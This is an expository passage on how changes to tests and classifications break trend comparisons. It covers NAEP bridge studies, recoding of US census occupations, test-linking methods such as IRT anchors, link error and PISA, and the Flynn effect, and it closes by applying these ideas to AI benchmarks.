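The effect was much larger among the weakest readers, mainly because the new accommodations brought in students with disabilities whom NAEP had previously excluded. Adding 3 points to every later score would have corrected the average but not the rest of the distribution. NAEP instead published both results for 2004 and broke the trend line at that year. Readers can compare earlier years with the result from the old procedure and later years with the result from the new one.

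When a revision has a more uniform effect, NAEP prefers to adjust the scores and continue the trend line. The adjustment is imprecise because the group that takes the old version is usually small, and the errors accumulate over successive revisions. Bridge studies are nevertheless now routine. Main NAEP moved to schools' own computers in 2026, and the National Assessment Governing Board's *Official Summary of Quarterly Governing Board Meeting* (2026) mentions planned bridge studies to support the change.

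### What the frozen series cost

The Long-Term Trend has changed more than its reputation suggests. Haertel shows that its objectives changed with every round in the 1970s, although Margaret Spellings, then education secretary, said it had been the "same exact test" for over 30 years. In 1984 the reading trend for 17-year-olds depended on 53 questions carried over from earlier rounds. Unlike main NAEP, the Long-Term Trend also has no full written plan for its content, so when NAEP needed replacement questions in 2004, the developers had to work out from the existing ones what the test was supposed to measure. This makes drift hard to rule out, although the series is meant to prevent it.

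Keeping questions the same can also change what they measure. The first reading objectives, from 1970, included using a library card catalogue, and the mathematics objectives for 17-year-olds included calculating with a slide rule. A question about a card catalogue would have tested an ordinary school skill in 1971, but today it would mostly test whether a child had ever heard of one. Haertel argues that reusing the same forms through the 1990s made the test gradually obsolete and may have impaired its ability to measure change. Science aged worst, and the board dropped it from the 2004 round because so much of its content was out of date. In 2016, Haertel found nothing clearly outdated among the published reading and mathematics questions, although they left out many advanced topics.

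The argument has continued. Mahnken (2026) reports in *Long-Term NAEP Shows Growth for 9-Year-Olds, More Disappointment for Teens* that Kirsten Baesler, who leads the Education Department's office for elementary and secondary education, has questioned whether the test is still "valid and accurate", given its format and some of its content. Julia Rafal-Baer, a member of the governing board, replied in effect that the test's consistency is the reason to keep it, since no other test provides such a long record. Both have a point, but main NAEP already covers newer content, and nobody can collect the older record again.

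### The Long-Term Trend in 2025 and 2026

*After years of declines, young students show gains in reading and math* (Carrillo, 2026) reports that more than 30,000 students took the latest Long-Term Trend tests between October 2024 and March 2025, still with pencil and paper. The results came out in June 2026. Nine-year-olds had gained 4 points in both subjects since 2022, and their reading average was back to its 2020 level and 10 points above 1971. Thirteen-year-olds had made no progress since 2023, and they read about as well as 13-year-olds did in 1971. The 4-point gain is slightly larger than the 3-point effect of the 2004 revision, so a procedural change of that size could hide most of a real improvement unless the old and new procedures were run in parallel.

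These results do not include 17-year-olds. The Trump administration cancelled their test in February 2025, as Education Week (2025) reported, although the 2002 law on NAEP calls for trend testing at ages 9, 13 and 17. That spring the National Assessment Governing Board also cut the round planned for 2029, citing the Education Department's demand for efficiencies, according to K-12 Dive (2026). The board restored some other tests in May 2026, but its *NAEP Assessment Schedule* (2026) lists only one more Long-Term Trend round before the end of 2036. That round will test ages 9 and 13 no earlier than 2033, at least eight years after the last one.

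## Occupational classifications that were revised under the same titles

Governments and researchers use censuses and labour surveys to see which kinds of work are growing and who does them. These surveys sort people into several hundred occupations, and the US Census Bureau revises its list about every ten years. A revision can keep a title such as "manager" but change which jobs are counted under it. The number of managers may then rise or fall even though nobody has changed jobs, much as a benchmark score can change even though the model is the same.

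### From a job to a code

The Census Bureau asks people for their job title and main duties. A coder looks up the answers in an index, checks the industry and type of employer, and picks a three-digit code. Researchers often attach other measures to the code, such as prestige scores, so any change in the coding also affects those measures.

Smith, Crovitz and Walsh (1988), in *Measuring Occupation*, describe how much judgement it takes to assign jobs to occupational codes. Someone who answers the phone, types and files could fall under several codes, but coders recognise the mixture as a secretary's job. They had no such convention for a "maintenance coordinator" who set up dryers for circuit boards and also ordered spare parts. Supervisors are especially hard to place, because a "senior" or "head" worker may run a team while doing the same work as its members. A classification needs a rule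 for such workers, and a new rule can reclassify many of them at once.

### Managers before and after 1980

Occupational categories were revised under the same titles for the 1980 census, when federal agencies adopted a common scheme, the Standard Occupational Classification. The Census Bureau's *The Relationship Between the 1970 and 1980 Industry and Occupation Classification Systems* reports that most 1980 occupation categories are not comparable to similar ones from 1970 or earlier. Yet the list grew only from 441 categories to 503 in this revision, compared with 297 to 441 in the previous one. The number of new categories is therefore a poor guide to how much comparability a revision removes.

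Under the new rules, managers who do some of the same work as the people they supervise are classified with those people. Proprietors and many sales managers therefore moved into sales, and managers of skilled production work moved into the craft group. Accountants and personnel specialists moved from the professions into the managerial group. Rytina and Bianchi (1984), in *Occupational reclassification and changes in distribution by gender*, applied both sets of codes to workers from the 1970 census. Managers made up 8.1 per cent of the workforce under the old codes and 7.5 per cent under the new ones. This net change is small because large flows in and out of the group nearly cancelled, so it is a poor measure of how much the group's membership changed.

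More than half of this group sat in a single catch-all category, "managers, not elsewhere classified". Some of its members may hardly have been managers. *Updated unified category system for 1960-2000 Census occupations* (Meyer, 2010) analysed a sample in which 93 of the 124 people coded as "research workers" under the 1970 codes went into the catch-all and 29 became technicians. The better-paid and better-educated ones tended to become technicians, the reverse of what one would expect if the others were really managing people.

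Rytina and Bianchi asked whether women had moved into jobs that men used to hold. The table gives women's percentage share of several groups, and its last two columns split the total change, in percentage points.

| Group | 1970, old codes | 1970, new codes | 1980, new codes | Due to new codes | Change over the decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | 16.7 | 18.5 | 30.5 | +1.8 | +12.0 |
| Technicians | 23.8 | 34.4 | 43.8 | +10.6 | +9.4 |
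| Handlers and labourers | 8.3 | 17.5 | 19.8 | +9.2 | +2.3 |
| Craft workers | 5.0 | 7.3 | 7.8 | +2.3 | +0.5 |
| Farming, forestry and fishing | 10.0 | 9.1 | 14.9 | −0.9 | +5.8 |

A researcher who ignored the revision would have got roughly the right answer for managers, but would have reported that women's share of handlers and labourers more than doubled, when four fifths of that rise came from the new codes. One cause was that the revision moved 92 per cent of packers and wrappers, most of them women, into this group from another. It also moved almost all of the country's 240,000 practical nurses from service workers to technicians.

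Other conclusions hardly depended on the codes. About 59 per cent of detailed occupations were male-dominated in 1970 under either scheme, and about three quarters of women worked in female-dominated ones. Rytina and Bianchi found that occupational segregation by sex declined during the 1970s. The sociologist Jerry Jacobs also found a decline, using 1971 and 1981 figures from the Current Population Survey, a monthly household survey that kept the 1970 codes until January 1983, so the trend does not depend on the new codes.

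### Coding the same people twice

The table can show the 1970 workforce under the new codes because the Census Bureau still had the 1970 questionnaires on microfilm. Its staff drew a random sample of 127,125 records and gave each one a 1980 code alongside its 1970 code, a procedure called double coding. A bridge study of a test has to recruit new test-takers, but the coders could reuse the original answers, so both codes were based on the same description of the same person's job.

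The coders weren't always the same, though, and two coders can disagree even under one scheme. Weidman (1989), in *Industry and Occupation Imputation*, explains that staff therefore coded the sample under the 1970 scheme a second time and settled any differences. Each record then had its original 1970 code, a corrected 1970 code and a 1980 code. Without the corrected code, some coding errors from 1970 would have looked like effects of the revision.

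In 1988, Smith and his colleagues had separate coders apply the old and new schemes to job descriptions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. To find mistakes, they flagged every job whose pair of codes the Census Bureau had never recorded together. A plumber under the old scheme, for instance, could have only four of the new codes. They expected respondents' own jobs to need the fewest corrections, but the jobs of spouses and fathers needed fewer, perhaps because respondents described their own jobs more fully, which gave coders more to misread. The corrections barely changed how strongly occupation correlated with income or education, since most wrong codes were close to the right ones. Such errors are therefore less of a concern for studies of broad social patterns than for counts of small occupations, where a few dozen wrong codes could matter.

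Double coding makes it possible to build a crosswalk, which is a table that shows where the members of each old category went. Meyer and Osborne (2005), in *Proposed Category System for 1960-2000 Census Occupations*, reproduce several examples. People in the 1970 category "bank officers and financial managers" were divided like this:

| 1980 category | Share of the 1970 category |
|---|---|
| Financial managers | 47% |
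| Other financial officers | 34% |
| Managers and administrators, not elsewhere classified | 12% |
| Bank tellers | 4% |
| General office supervisors | 3% |

The old and new titles both include "financial managers", but fewer than half of the people in the old category belong to the new one. Some other categories matched far better: about 86 per cent of accountants became "accountants and auditors", and every computer systems analyst in the table stayed under a nearly identical title. Rytina and Bianchi calculated that about seven tenths of the 1970 workforce fell under new codes in which at least 80 per cent of the people had shared a single old code. The match was worst among managers and machine operators.

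A crosswalk is enough for converting totals. If a town had 1,000 bank officers and financial managers in 1970, the best estimate is that about 470 would be financial managers under the new codes. This assumes that the town resembles the country, and using the same shares for 1978 would also assume that the mix of jobs in the old category had not changed since 1970. But a researcher who wants to study financial managers' pay needs to know which 470 people to pick, and the shares can't identify them. Choosing at random would mix tellers with senior executives and make financial managers look more like the rest of the old category than they were.

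### Filling in the missing codes

Recoding millions of records by hand would have cost too much, so the Census Bureau and the Social Science Research Council used the double-coded sample to impute (fill in by prediction) new codes for about 1.7 million other people from the 1970 census. Weidman documents the project. For occupations, the predictions used each person's old code, sex, race, age, education, earnings, type of employer, and hours and weeks of work.

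The calculation asked a series of yes-or-no questions. Weidman illustrates it with an industry category, because the project treated industries in the same way. Of the sample records that the old scheme placed under "libraries", 189 went to one new category and 8, 3 and 2 went to three others. One model estimated the chance that a person belonged with the 189 and not with the remaining 13. If the answer was no, another model compared the 8 with the remaining 5, and a last one compared the 3 with the 2. Each model had the same form:

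P(yes) = exp(x′β) / [1 + exp(x′β)]

Here x describes the person and β contains the model's weight for each characteristic. If personal characteristics made no difference, the first chance would be 189/202, or about 94 per cent, for everyone. With the weights, it could be higher for an older woman who works full time and lower for a young man who works part time. A random number then determined each person's code, so a category with a 6 per cent chance received about 6 per cent of such people. Always choosing the most likely code would have left the smaller categories empty.

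Many of these models had very little data. Each industry model divided people into 2,304 combinations of characteristics, and some models were fitted to only four records. With so little data, the usual method of estimating the weights can fail. If all three women in a small group received the same code, for example, the best-fitting weight for sex is infinite. Clogg, Rubin and colleagues (1991) explain in *Multiple Imputation of Industry and Occupation Codes in Census Public-Use Samples* that the team avoided this in hundreds of models by adding a small fraction of an imaginary person to every combination. This pulled the estimates towards each characteristic having no effect unless the real data showed otherwise.

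The result is still a guess, and a researcher who treats it as a fact will be overconfident. The project therefore gave each person five imputed codes. Each of the five came from a different plausible set of weights as well as a different random number. A researcher runs the whole analysis five times and looks at how much the answers vary. This is multiple imputation, a method developed by the statistician Donald Rubin, who advised the project. His formula for the total uncertainty is

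T = W + (1 + 1/m)B

where m is the number of imputations, W is the average sampling variance within one analysis, and B is the variance between the answers.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the five analyses put women's share of financial managers at 18, 19, 20, 21 and 22 per cent, each with a standard error of 1 point. The average is 20, W is 1 and B is 2.5, so T is 1 + 1.2 × 2.5 = 4. The standard error is the square root of T, or 2 points. Using only one set of codes would have given a standard error of 1 point, half the correct figure. Schenker, Treiman and Weidman (1993), in *Analyses of Public Use Decennial Census Data*, found this kind of understatement when they analysed the real files.

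Weidman notes that a variable left out of a multiple imputation model has no effect on the imputed codes. The industry models included region, for example, but the occupation models did not. Two bank officers with the same characteristics, one from Alabama and one from New York, therefore had the same chance of being coded as a financial manager in the imputed data. If banks in the two states organised their work differently, a study of regional differences would miss part of the difference.

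### Merging categories until they match

The Census Bureau's 2000 codes created the same problem. According to *Occupational and industry classification systems used in the Current Population Survey*, they caused "a complete break in comparability" at every level of detail when the survey adopted them. Personal financial advisers, for instance, got their own category, but 58 per cent of those in Meyer's double-coded sample from 2000 to 2002 counted as sales workers in financial services under the old codes. A researcher following occupations over forty years would have to deal with several such breaks, and the five-code files cover only one.

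A simpler approach is to merge categories until the same ones exist in every census. Meyer and Osborne did this for 1960 to 2000, starting from the 504 categories of the 1990 census and ending with 389. If one census counted tile setters and roofers separately and another counted them together, the merged list has to combine them. Midwives and chiropractors had separate codes in 1960 and 1970 but not afterwards, so the list puts them under "other health and therapy jobs". It also counts apprentice electricians as electricians, so it cannot show whether fewer people are training for the trade.

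Merging categories still requires judgement. In 1970 one category covered retail sales workers other than clerks. By 1980 it had been split by product, and the largest part, with 37 per cent of the workers, was for sellers of motor vehicles and boats. Matching the old category to that part would have mislabelled people who sold furniture and televisions. Meyer and Osborne instead put the old category under "salespersons, not elsewhere classified", which is accurate but not very informative.

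They also had to decide what makes an occupation the same over time. A category defined by particular tasks or a technology can shrink or vanish when new technology arrives, as happened to blacksmiths after 1970. If the category is instead defined by what a worker does for other people, it can last indefinitely while the work changes. They give the example of nurses, whose category has stayed the same although technology has transformed their work. Meyer later wrote that he had preferred to define categories by function wherever there was a choice. This allows longer trends, but more of the change in work happens inside the categories, where counts of workers cannot show it.

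Meyer and Osborne checked the list by looking for sudden jumps between censuses in an occupation's average income, income inequality or share of the workforce. A sharp jump probably means that the occupation's definition changed. They present the check only as a way to catch gross errors. Their list did about as well on it as an older list based on the 1950 census. The check would miss a change of definition that didn't affect these measures.

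About 15 per cent of all combinations of category and census year have nobody in them. For example, the 1960 census put statisticians and actuaries under one code, and Meyer and Osborne assigned them all to the larger group, so no actuaries appear in the data until 1970. The economists David Autor and David Dorn avoided such gaps in their own harmonised list by starting their complete series after the worst break. Dorn writes in *Data Access Policy* that every category exists from 1980 to 2008, but only some exist in the censuses of 1950 to 1970.

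Meyer returned to the problem in 2010 and tried to fill some of the empty categories by imputation. Unlike the census project, he gave each person a single code. His counts make it possible to compare the results with a much cruder rule that gives everyone the most common new code:

| 1970 category | Correct codes, Meyer's imputation | Correct codes, most common code for all |
|---|---|---|
| Personnel and labour relations workers | 73% | 78% |
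| Research workers | 77% | 75% |
| Payroll and timekeeping workers | 89% | 90% |
| Private housekeepers | 61% | 59% |
| Cleaners | 90% | 57% |

In four of the five cases, the imputation places individuals no better, or only barely better, than the crude rule does. It can still be worth using, because the crude rule would classify every personnel manager as a specialist and leave the managers' category empty.

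Cleaners are the clear success of the imputation, but they also show its risk of circularity. The imputation had to separate "maids and housemen" from "janitors and cleaners", and it relied mainly on sex. In Meyer's model, being a woman multiplies the odds of the first category by about 67. A researcher who used these codes to ask how many maids were women would mostly recover the assumption that went into them. Meyer raises this problem but does not think it serious, because sex is only one of several predictors. That defence is weak for cleaners, where sex is the main predictor. The census project faced less of this risk because its double-coded sample came from the same census as the records it filled in. Meyer, by contrast, separated actuaries from statisticians in 1960 with patterns from 1970 to 1990, so any change in who became an actuary during the 1960s would be hard to see in his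 results.

### When jobs change and their descriptions do not

A classification can also fail in the opposite way, by staying the same while the work changes. The Dictionary of Occupational Titles, a US Labor Department reference work, described thousands of jobs and rated what each required of workers. Its third edition appeared in 1965 and its fourth in 1977. Ann Miller and colleagues, who reviewed it for the National Academy of Sciences in 1980, criticised the fourth edition for carrying over old descriptions and ratings. Pamela Cain and Donald Treiman made the same criticism in a 1981 article. If a job had the same rating in both editions, either the job had not changed or nobody had reassessed it. Comparing the two editions would therefore make work seem more stable than it was.

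Researchers still build this kind of stability into their data, often deliberately. Autor and Dorn's files give each occupation one set of scores for abstract, routine and manual tasks, based on the 1977 dictionary. The average routine score of all jobs in year t is then

Rₜ = Σ sₜⱼ rⱼ

where sₜⱼ is the share of workers in occupation j and rⱼ is that occupation's routine score, which has no date. The average can change only if people move between occupations. Suppose that bookkeepers are 10 per cent of workers and score 8 out of 10, and that software then takes over the copying, so that their true score falls to 5. The economy's average should drop by 0.3, but the formula shows no change at all. Fixed scores suit a study of whether routine occupations are shrinking, because they keep changes in the ratings out of the trend. They cannot show whether the remaining jobs have become less routine.

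The dictionary's successor is O*NET, an online database of occupations and their tasks. Its staff update only some occupations at a time, so each release mixes recent and older information. A comparison of two releases can therefore show change only in the occupations that staff updated between them, whatever happened in the workplace. The database records the date of each rating, and anyone measuring a trend should first check those dates and exclude occupations whose ratings were not updated.

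Some measures of AI depend on these categories. OpenAI's GDPval tests models on work from 44 occupations, and Anthropic's Economic Index sorts conversations with Claude by the O*NET task they most resemble. The share of conversations about bookkeeping could rise because more bookkeepers use Claude, or because a new version of the task list describes bookkeeping more broadly. Sorting one sample of conversations under both lists would show how much of the rise came from the new list, as double coding did for the 1970 census.

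## How scores from two versions are put on one scale

Double coding can show where the members of an old occupation went, but scores raise a further problem because 60 points on an old test may reflect more or less ability than 60 points on its replacement. Linking methods convert scores from one version to the scale of the other. The National Academies' *Coming to Terms* describes their goal as comparing one student's performance on one test with other students' performance on different tests.

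The National Research Council's *Technical Aspects of Links* (1999) compares linking test scores to converting temperatures. Celsius converts exactly to Fahrenheit because both scales measure the same quantity, and the same formula works whatever substance the thermometer is in. But two versions of a test may measure slightly different things, in which case a conversion that is right for one group of test-takers can be wrong for another.

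### From equating to moderation

Mislevy (1992), in *Linking Educational Assessments*, discussed several ways to report different assessments in common terms, but warned against believing that statistics can make all tests comparable. He and Robert Linn, who wrote on the subject a year later, distinguished methods that differ in how much they promise:

- Equating is for versions built to the same plan, such as two forms of an entrance exam with different questions of the same kinds. Afterwards the scores should be interchangeable.
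- Calibration joins tests of the same construct that differ in length, difficulty or reliability, such as a full benchmark and a 100-item subset. *Linking and Equating Terminology* describes it as putting the scores "in the same frame of reference". The subset gives a less precise estimate of the same ability.
- Projection predicts a score on one test from a score on a test of something else, much as height weakly predicts weight.
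- Moderation matches results on different tests without assuming that they measure the same thing. It can rely on statistics, for example by treating the top tenth on each test as equivalent, or on judges who decide which standards correspond.

The terms are not entirely settled. Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, avoids "calibration" because specialists also use it for fitting a statistical model to test data.

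Equating and projection use formulas that look almost the same. If x is a score on test X, the simplest way to align it with test Y is

y = μ_Y + (σ_Y / σ_X)(x − μ_X)

where μ is the average score and σ the standard deviation. Someone two standard deviations above average on X gets a converted score two standard deviations above average on Y. A prediction multiplies the second term by ρ, the correlation between the tests:

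y = μ_Y + ρ(σ_Y / σ_X)(x − μ_X)

Suppose version X has an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, version Y has an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 20, and the correlation between them is 0.6. A score of 70 on X aligns with 100 on Y, but the predicted score on Y is only 84, because some of what put this person ahead on X won't help on Y. Predicting back from 84 gives about 57 on X, not 70. Prediction cannot put two versions on one scale because predicting Y from X and predicting X from Y give different matches between scores.

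Alignment works in both directions, but it produces a conversion for any two sets of numbers, even random ones. Moses reports a rule of thumb for when the conversion is useful. If scores on X and Y have a correlation of ρ, knowing a person's score on X reduces the uncertainty about their score on Y by the proportion 1 − √(1 − ρ²). Some specialists want a reduction of at least half, which requires a correlation of at least 0.866. A correlation of 0.6 reduces the uncertainty by only a fifth. The MMPI-2's RC3 scale had a correlation of 0.01 with the Hysteria scale it replaced, so a table converting one to the other would be worthless.

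### What equating requires

Moses lists six requirements for equating. The two versions must measure the same construct, and people must take them under the same conditions, including timing, instructions, aids and scoring procedures. Both versions must be highly and equally reliable. The conversion must work the same way in both directions and hold for every group of test-takers. People at any level of ability should have no reason to prefer one version.

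The reliability requirement matters even when two versions are equally hard on average, because converting scores cannot remove the effects of a difference in reliability. If the pass mark is 70 per cent, a weak candidate is more likely to pass a noisy 20-item test than a precise 200-item one, because luck affects the shorter test more. For the same reason, a strong candidate is more likely to pass the longer test.

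Specialists treat the six requirements as ideals because real tests rarely meet all of them. The 1986 reading assessment did not meet the requirement about conditions because questions were moved around in the booklets, and new marking criteria in τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark, violated the one about scoring. In both cases, most of the questions or tasks stayed the same.

The requirement that the link hold across groups is the easiest to check with data. Dorans and Holland (2000), in *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests*, point out that equating functions should be the same in every population by definition, and that this can fail when two tests are not equatable. They introduced measures of how badly it fails. For a given score x, one of them is

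RMSD(x) = √( Σ w_g [e_g(x) − e(x)]² ) / σ_Y

where e(x) is the converted score based on everyone, e_g(x) is the converted score based on group g alone, and w_g is that group's share of the test-takers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a revision costs models trained for long reasoning 2 points and other models 8, and that there are equally many of each. The overall link adds back 5 points, which is wrong by 3 for every model. If scores have a standard deviation of 15, the RMSD is 0.2.

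Tables that convert scores between the ACT and the SAT, the two main American college admissions tests, fail this check. Moses explains that the right conversion differs by sex and ethnic group, largely because mathematics made up a quarter of the ACT score and half of the SAT score in the versions compared. A student who is better at mathematics than at reading gains from taking the SAT, and no single table can correct for that. A benchmark whose share of coding tasks rose from a quarter to half would create the same problem for models that specialise in code.

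### Ability and difficulty on one scale

A more flexible way to link versions works with individual items. It uses item response theory, the family of models that NAEP adopted in 1984. In the common logistic form, the chance that a test-taker of ability θ answers an item correctly is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp[−a(θ − b)])

where b is the item's difficulty and a describes how sharply it separates strong test-takers from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50 per cent. With a set to 1, a test-taker one unit above the item's difficulty has a 73 per cent chance, and one unit below it a 27 per cent chance. The units are called logits. The version with the same a for every item is known as the Rasch model.

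The predictions depend only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves them unchanged. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and each new analysis has its own. An ability estimate of 1.5 on last year's test could represent a very different ability from an estimate of 1.5 on this year's.

Anchor items, which appear in both versions, make it possible to join the two scales. Each anchor gets one difficulty estimate from the old data and one from the new data. Under the mean-sigma method, named after the mean and the standard deviation, these estimates determine the conversion:

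A = σ(b_old) / σ(b_new)

B = μ(b_old) − A × μ(b_new)

θ_old = A × θ_new + B

Here A corrects for a difference in unit size and B for a difference in the zero point. Suppose four anchors have difficulties of −1, 0, 1 and 2 in the new analysis and −0.7, 0.5, 1.7 and 2.9 in the old one. The old values are spread 1.2 times as widely, so A is 1.2. The old values average 1.1 and the new ones 0.5, so B is 1.1 − 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.5. A test-taker with an ability of 1.5 on the new scale has an ability of 1.2 × 1.5 + 0.5 = 2.3 on the old one. The same conversion applies to the difficulties of items that appear only in the new version.

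If the units already match, only B is needed, and *linking and equating* (2014) notes that one anchor would in principle be enough, as with two thermometers whose zero points differ. In practice, estimates for single items are noisy and some items change. Moses repeats a long-standing recommendation to use at least 20 anchors or 20 per cent of the test. The anchors should represent the test's whole content, appear in similar positions in both versions, and be checked for any that behave differently in the two groups.

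### Link error

The four anchors in the example fit one line perfectly, which real anchors never do. After the conversion, some real anchors look harder than before and others look easier, so a different selection of anchors would give a slightly different conversion. Monseur and Berezner note in *The Computation of Equating Errors in International Surveys in Education* (2007) that the choice of anchors would not matter if the Rasch model described the items perfectly, but that it never quite does.

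Link error measures this uncertainty. When the conversion is a simple shift, it is the standard deviation of the anchors' shifts in difficulty, divided by the square root of the number of anchors:

link error = SD(shifts) / √L

With 40 anchors whose shifts have a standard deviation of 0.6 logits, the link error is 0.6/√40, or about 0.095. For an item that a test-taker has an even chance of answering, that is worth a little over 2 percentage points. The error of a trend combines it with the errors of the two scores:

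SE(trend) = √(SE₁² + SE₂² + link error²)

Suppose the old and new ability estimates each have a standard error of 0.05, and ability appears to have risen by 0.2. Without link error, the standard error of the rise is 0.071, so the rise looks clearly real at 2.8 standard errors. Including the link error of 0.095 increases the standard error to 0.118, and the rise is then only 1.7 standard errors, below the usual threshold of about 2. Testing more people would reduce the standard errors of the two ability estimates but would do little to reduce the link error. Halving the link error would take 160 anchors.

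Link errors also build up when each version is linked only to the one before. After nine links with independent errors of 0.095, the accumulated error is three times as large, about 0.29. Between 1994 and 2016, the SAT program linked each new form to four older ones, which reduced this risk and made faulty links easier to spot. A 1975 study had found that the scales of the SAT's verbal and mathematics sections both drifted between 1963 and 1973.

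The formula treats the anchors as a random sample of possible items, so it can miss a change that affects them all. If every anchor had become half a logit easier because the answers had leaked, the shifts would all be equal and the link error would be zero. Linking would hold the anchors at their old difficulty, and so overestimate both the difficulty of the new items and the ability of every new test-taker by half a logit.

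### How PISA links its rounds

The Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA) tests 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which runs it, repeats some items in each round to link the results. The OECD's *Scaling PISA Cognitive Data* (2014) describes how analysts linked the 2012 results to those from 2009. They estimated the items' difficulties from the 2012 data and calculated the shift that would give the common items the same average difficulty as in 2009. They then estimated the students' abilities from the 2012 difficulties and applied the shift to those ability estimates. This amounts to the mean-sigma method with A fixed at 1.

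Norway shows what link error does to a trend. Its average mathematics score was 495 in 2003 and 498 in 2009, with standard errors of 2.38 and 2.40. The link error between the two rounds was 1.99 points, so the standard error of the change was

√(2.38² + 2.40² + 1.99²) = 3.92

The 3-point gain is well within the margin of error. A change would have to reach nearly 8 points to be statistically significant, and many of the differences reported in the news are smaller than that.

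PISA's first way of estimating link error treated every item as independent. Monseur and Berezner showed that this was inadequate, because PISA groups its items into units that share a text or a problem, and items in a unit can shift together. It also gave too little weight to items worth several points. From 2006 the OECD used

link error = √( Σ m_j² (c_j − c)² / [K(K − 1) m²] )

where K is the number of units, m_j is the number of points in unit j, m is the average number of points per unit, c_j is the average shift in unit j, and c is the average of those shifts. Suppose the 40 anchors from the earlier example came in ten units of four, and the items in each unit shifted by the same amount. The link error would be about 0.6/√10, or 0.19, twice the simple estimate. Many AI benchmarks also have clusters, such as several coding tasks from one software project.

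The estimation method changed again in 2015. *An examination of the linking error currently used in PISA* (2024) finds that the new link error reflects different aspects of uncertainty from the old one and is not a generalisation of it. Link errors published before and after that change are therefore not directly comparable.

Link error affects some comparisons much more than others. PISA applies one conversion to all countries, so if the link overestimates scores by 2 points, it does so for everyone. The 2 points cancel when someone compares two countries in the same round, or measures how the gap between girls and boys changed from one round to the next. The error matters when someone compares a country's averages from two different rounds.

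Showing that a trend has sped up or slowed down is harder still. Greece's mathematics score rose from 445 in 2003 to 459 in 2006 and 466 in 2009. The gain fell from 14 points to 7, but the standard error of that 7-point difference is 8.3, larger than the difference itself. The 2006 score is counted twice, as the end of one gain and the start of the next, so its sampling variance counts four times. Claims that AI progress is accelerating depend on the same kind of calculation.

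The OECD has sometimes decided not to link scores. The mathematics test covered two content areas in 2000 and four in 2003, and the OECD started a new scale because it considered the old one inappropriate for the broader test. It did the same for science in 2006, but also published a separate scale for 2003 and 2006 based only on the items common to both, so readers could still see a trend for that narrower content.

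The context in which anchor items appear also needs to stay stable, as the 1986 reading anomaly showed. When the OECD made some items public after the 2018 round, it had to rebuild the groups those items had belonged to. The OECD's *Scaling PISA data* (2023) says the rebuilding "minimized the changes".

The latest PISA round shows a kind of drift that linking test items cannot correct. *3 Takeaways From the Latest PISA Test of Reading, Math, and Science* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that the results released in September 2026 showed global declines in all three subjects and suggested that students from advantaged families had fallen back most. *One of the most striking conclusions from PISA 2025 may be wrong!* (Pedro, 2026) describes a working paper by Marc Colomer and colleagues that challenges the finding about advantaged students. PISA's index of social and economic status combines parents'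 occupations, parents' education and possessions in the home, and the OECD measured possessions quite differently in 2025 than in 2022. The index kept its name, but "advantaged" may now describe a somewhat different group of students. The rule that link errors cancel when comparing groups only helps if the groups are the same in both rounds.

### The same people on both versions

Anchor items are unnecessary if the same people take both complete versions. Unlike people in the equivalent groups of NAEP's bridge study, each person then takes two tests, so fatigue and practice can affect the second score. To separate the effect of practice from the difference between versions, researchers can have half the people take the old version first and the other half the new one. Because each person has a score on both versions, researchers can also calculate how strongly the scores correlate, which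 they cannot do directly with separate groups.

The psychologist James Flynn used studies of this kind to discover that performance on IQ tests had been rising for decades. Publishers periodically revise IQ tests and set the average score of a new sample of the population to 100, so the average stays at 100 however much performance changes. But people who took both an old and a new test usually scored higher on the old one. If a group averages 100 on a new test and 106 on one whose average was set 20 years earlier, the simplest explanation is that the population improved by 6 points in between.

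In a 1984 article, *The Mean IQ of Americans*, Flynn combined 73 such studies with about 7,500 participants and estimated that average performance in the United States had risen by 13.8 points between 1932 and 1978, or about 0.3 points a year. Changes to the 1986 reading assessment made a small decline look like a large one, whereas each revision of the IQ tests hid a real rise in scores, which became visible only when people took both versions. This comparison has a weakness, because a revision also replaces questions, and the new ones may be harder. To avoid this problem, Flynn looked in 1987 at tests that had stayed the same. On one of these, Dutch conscripts gained about 20 points between 1952 and 1982.

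These results established that scores had risen, but not that people had become more intelligent. That depends on measurement invariance, which means that people with the same underlying ability get the same scores on average, whichever generation they belong to. For the parts of an IQ test, the usual model is

score on part j = τ_j + λ_j η + error

where η is the underlying ability, λ_j is how strongly part j depends on it, and τ_j is the part's baseline. If τ and λ are the same for both generations, a rise in η should raise each part's score in proportion to λ. Suppose λ is 1 for a reasoning test and 0.8 for a vocabulary test. A 5-point rise in η should then produce gains of 5 and 4. If the gains are instead 9 and 1, a rise in this one ability cannot explain both.

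Jelte Wicherts and colleagues tested this in *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?* (2004). They reanalysed data from two generations of Dutch adults, Danish conscripts, Dutch secondary school students, and Dutch and Estonian children, using models with several underlying abilities. They concluded that invariance did not hold, so the gains could not be due only to increases in the abilities the tests were meant to measure. Some of the rise could have come from greater familiarity with tests or willingness to guess. Ability may still have improved, but the 13.8 points are not an estimate of that improvement.

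Suppose new AI models beat old ones by 30 points on coding tasks with public solutions and by 5 points on private tasks of similar difficulty and content. Running every model on the same version would measure the average gain accurately, but most of that gain would probably not come from better coding ability.

### When the test-takers are AI models

*A Measurement Science Roadmap* (Truong, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) argues that a table of students and questions has the same structure as a table of models and benchmark items, so the same methods apply to both. One study it describes used item response theory to choose items for 172 language models on 22 benchmarks. With 1 to 18 per cent of the items, the study estimated each model's full benchmark score to within 2 per cent. Some composite indices use similar methods but treat whole benchmarks as the items.

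AI evaluators have an advantage over Flynn because a model can take both versions without getting tired. It also won't learn from the first version unless someone trains it on that version or lets it keep a memory. When METR changed the tasks behind its time-horizon estimates, for instance, it re-ran older models. Evaluators can also repeat each task many times.

Developers retire old models, often within a few years, and evaluators cannot run a retired closed model on a new version of an evaluation. They can still compare it with newer models on the items that both versions share, but only if they kept its result on each item and not just its average. Keeping the full record of what an agent did is even better, because evaluators can then apply a new scoring rule to old behaviour, as τ²-bench's maintainers do.

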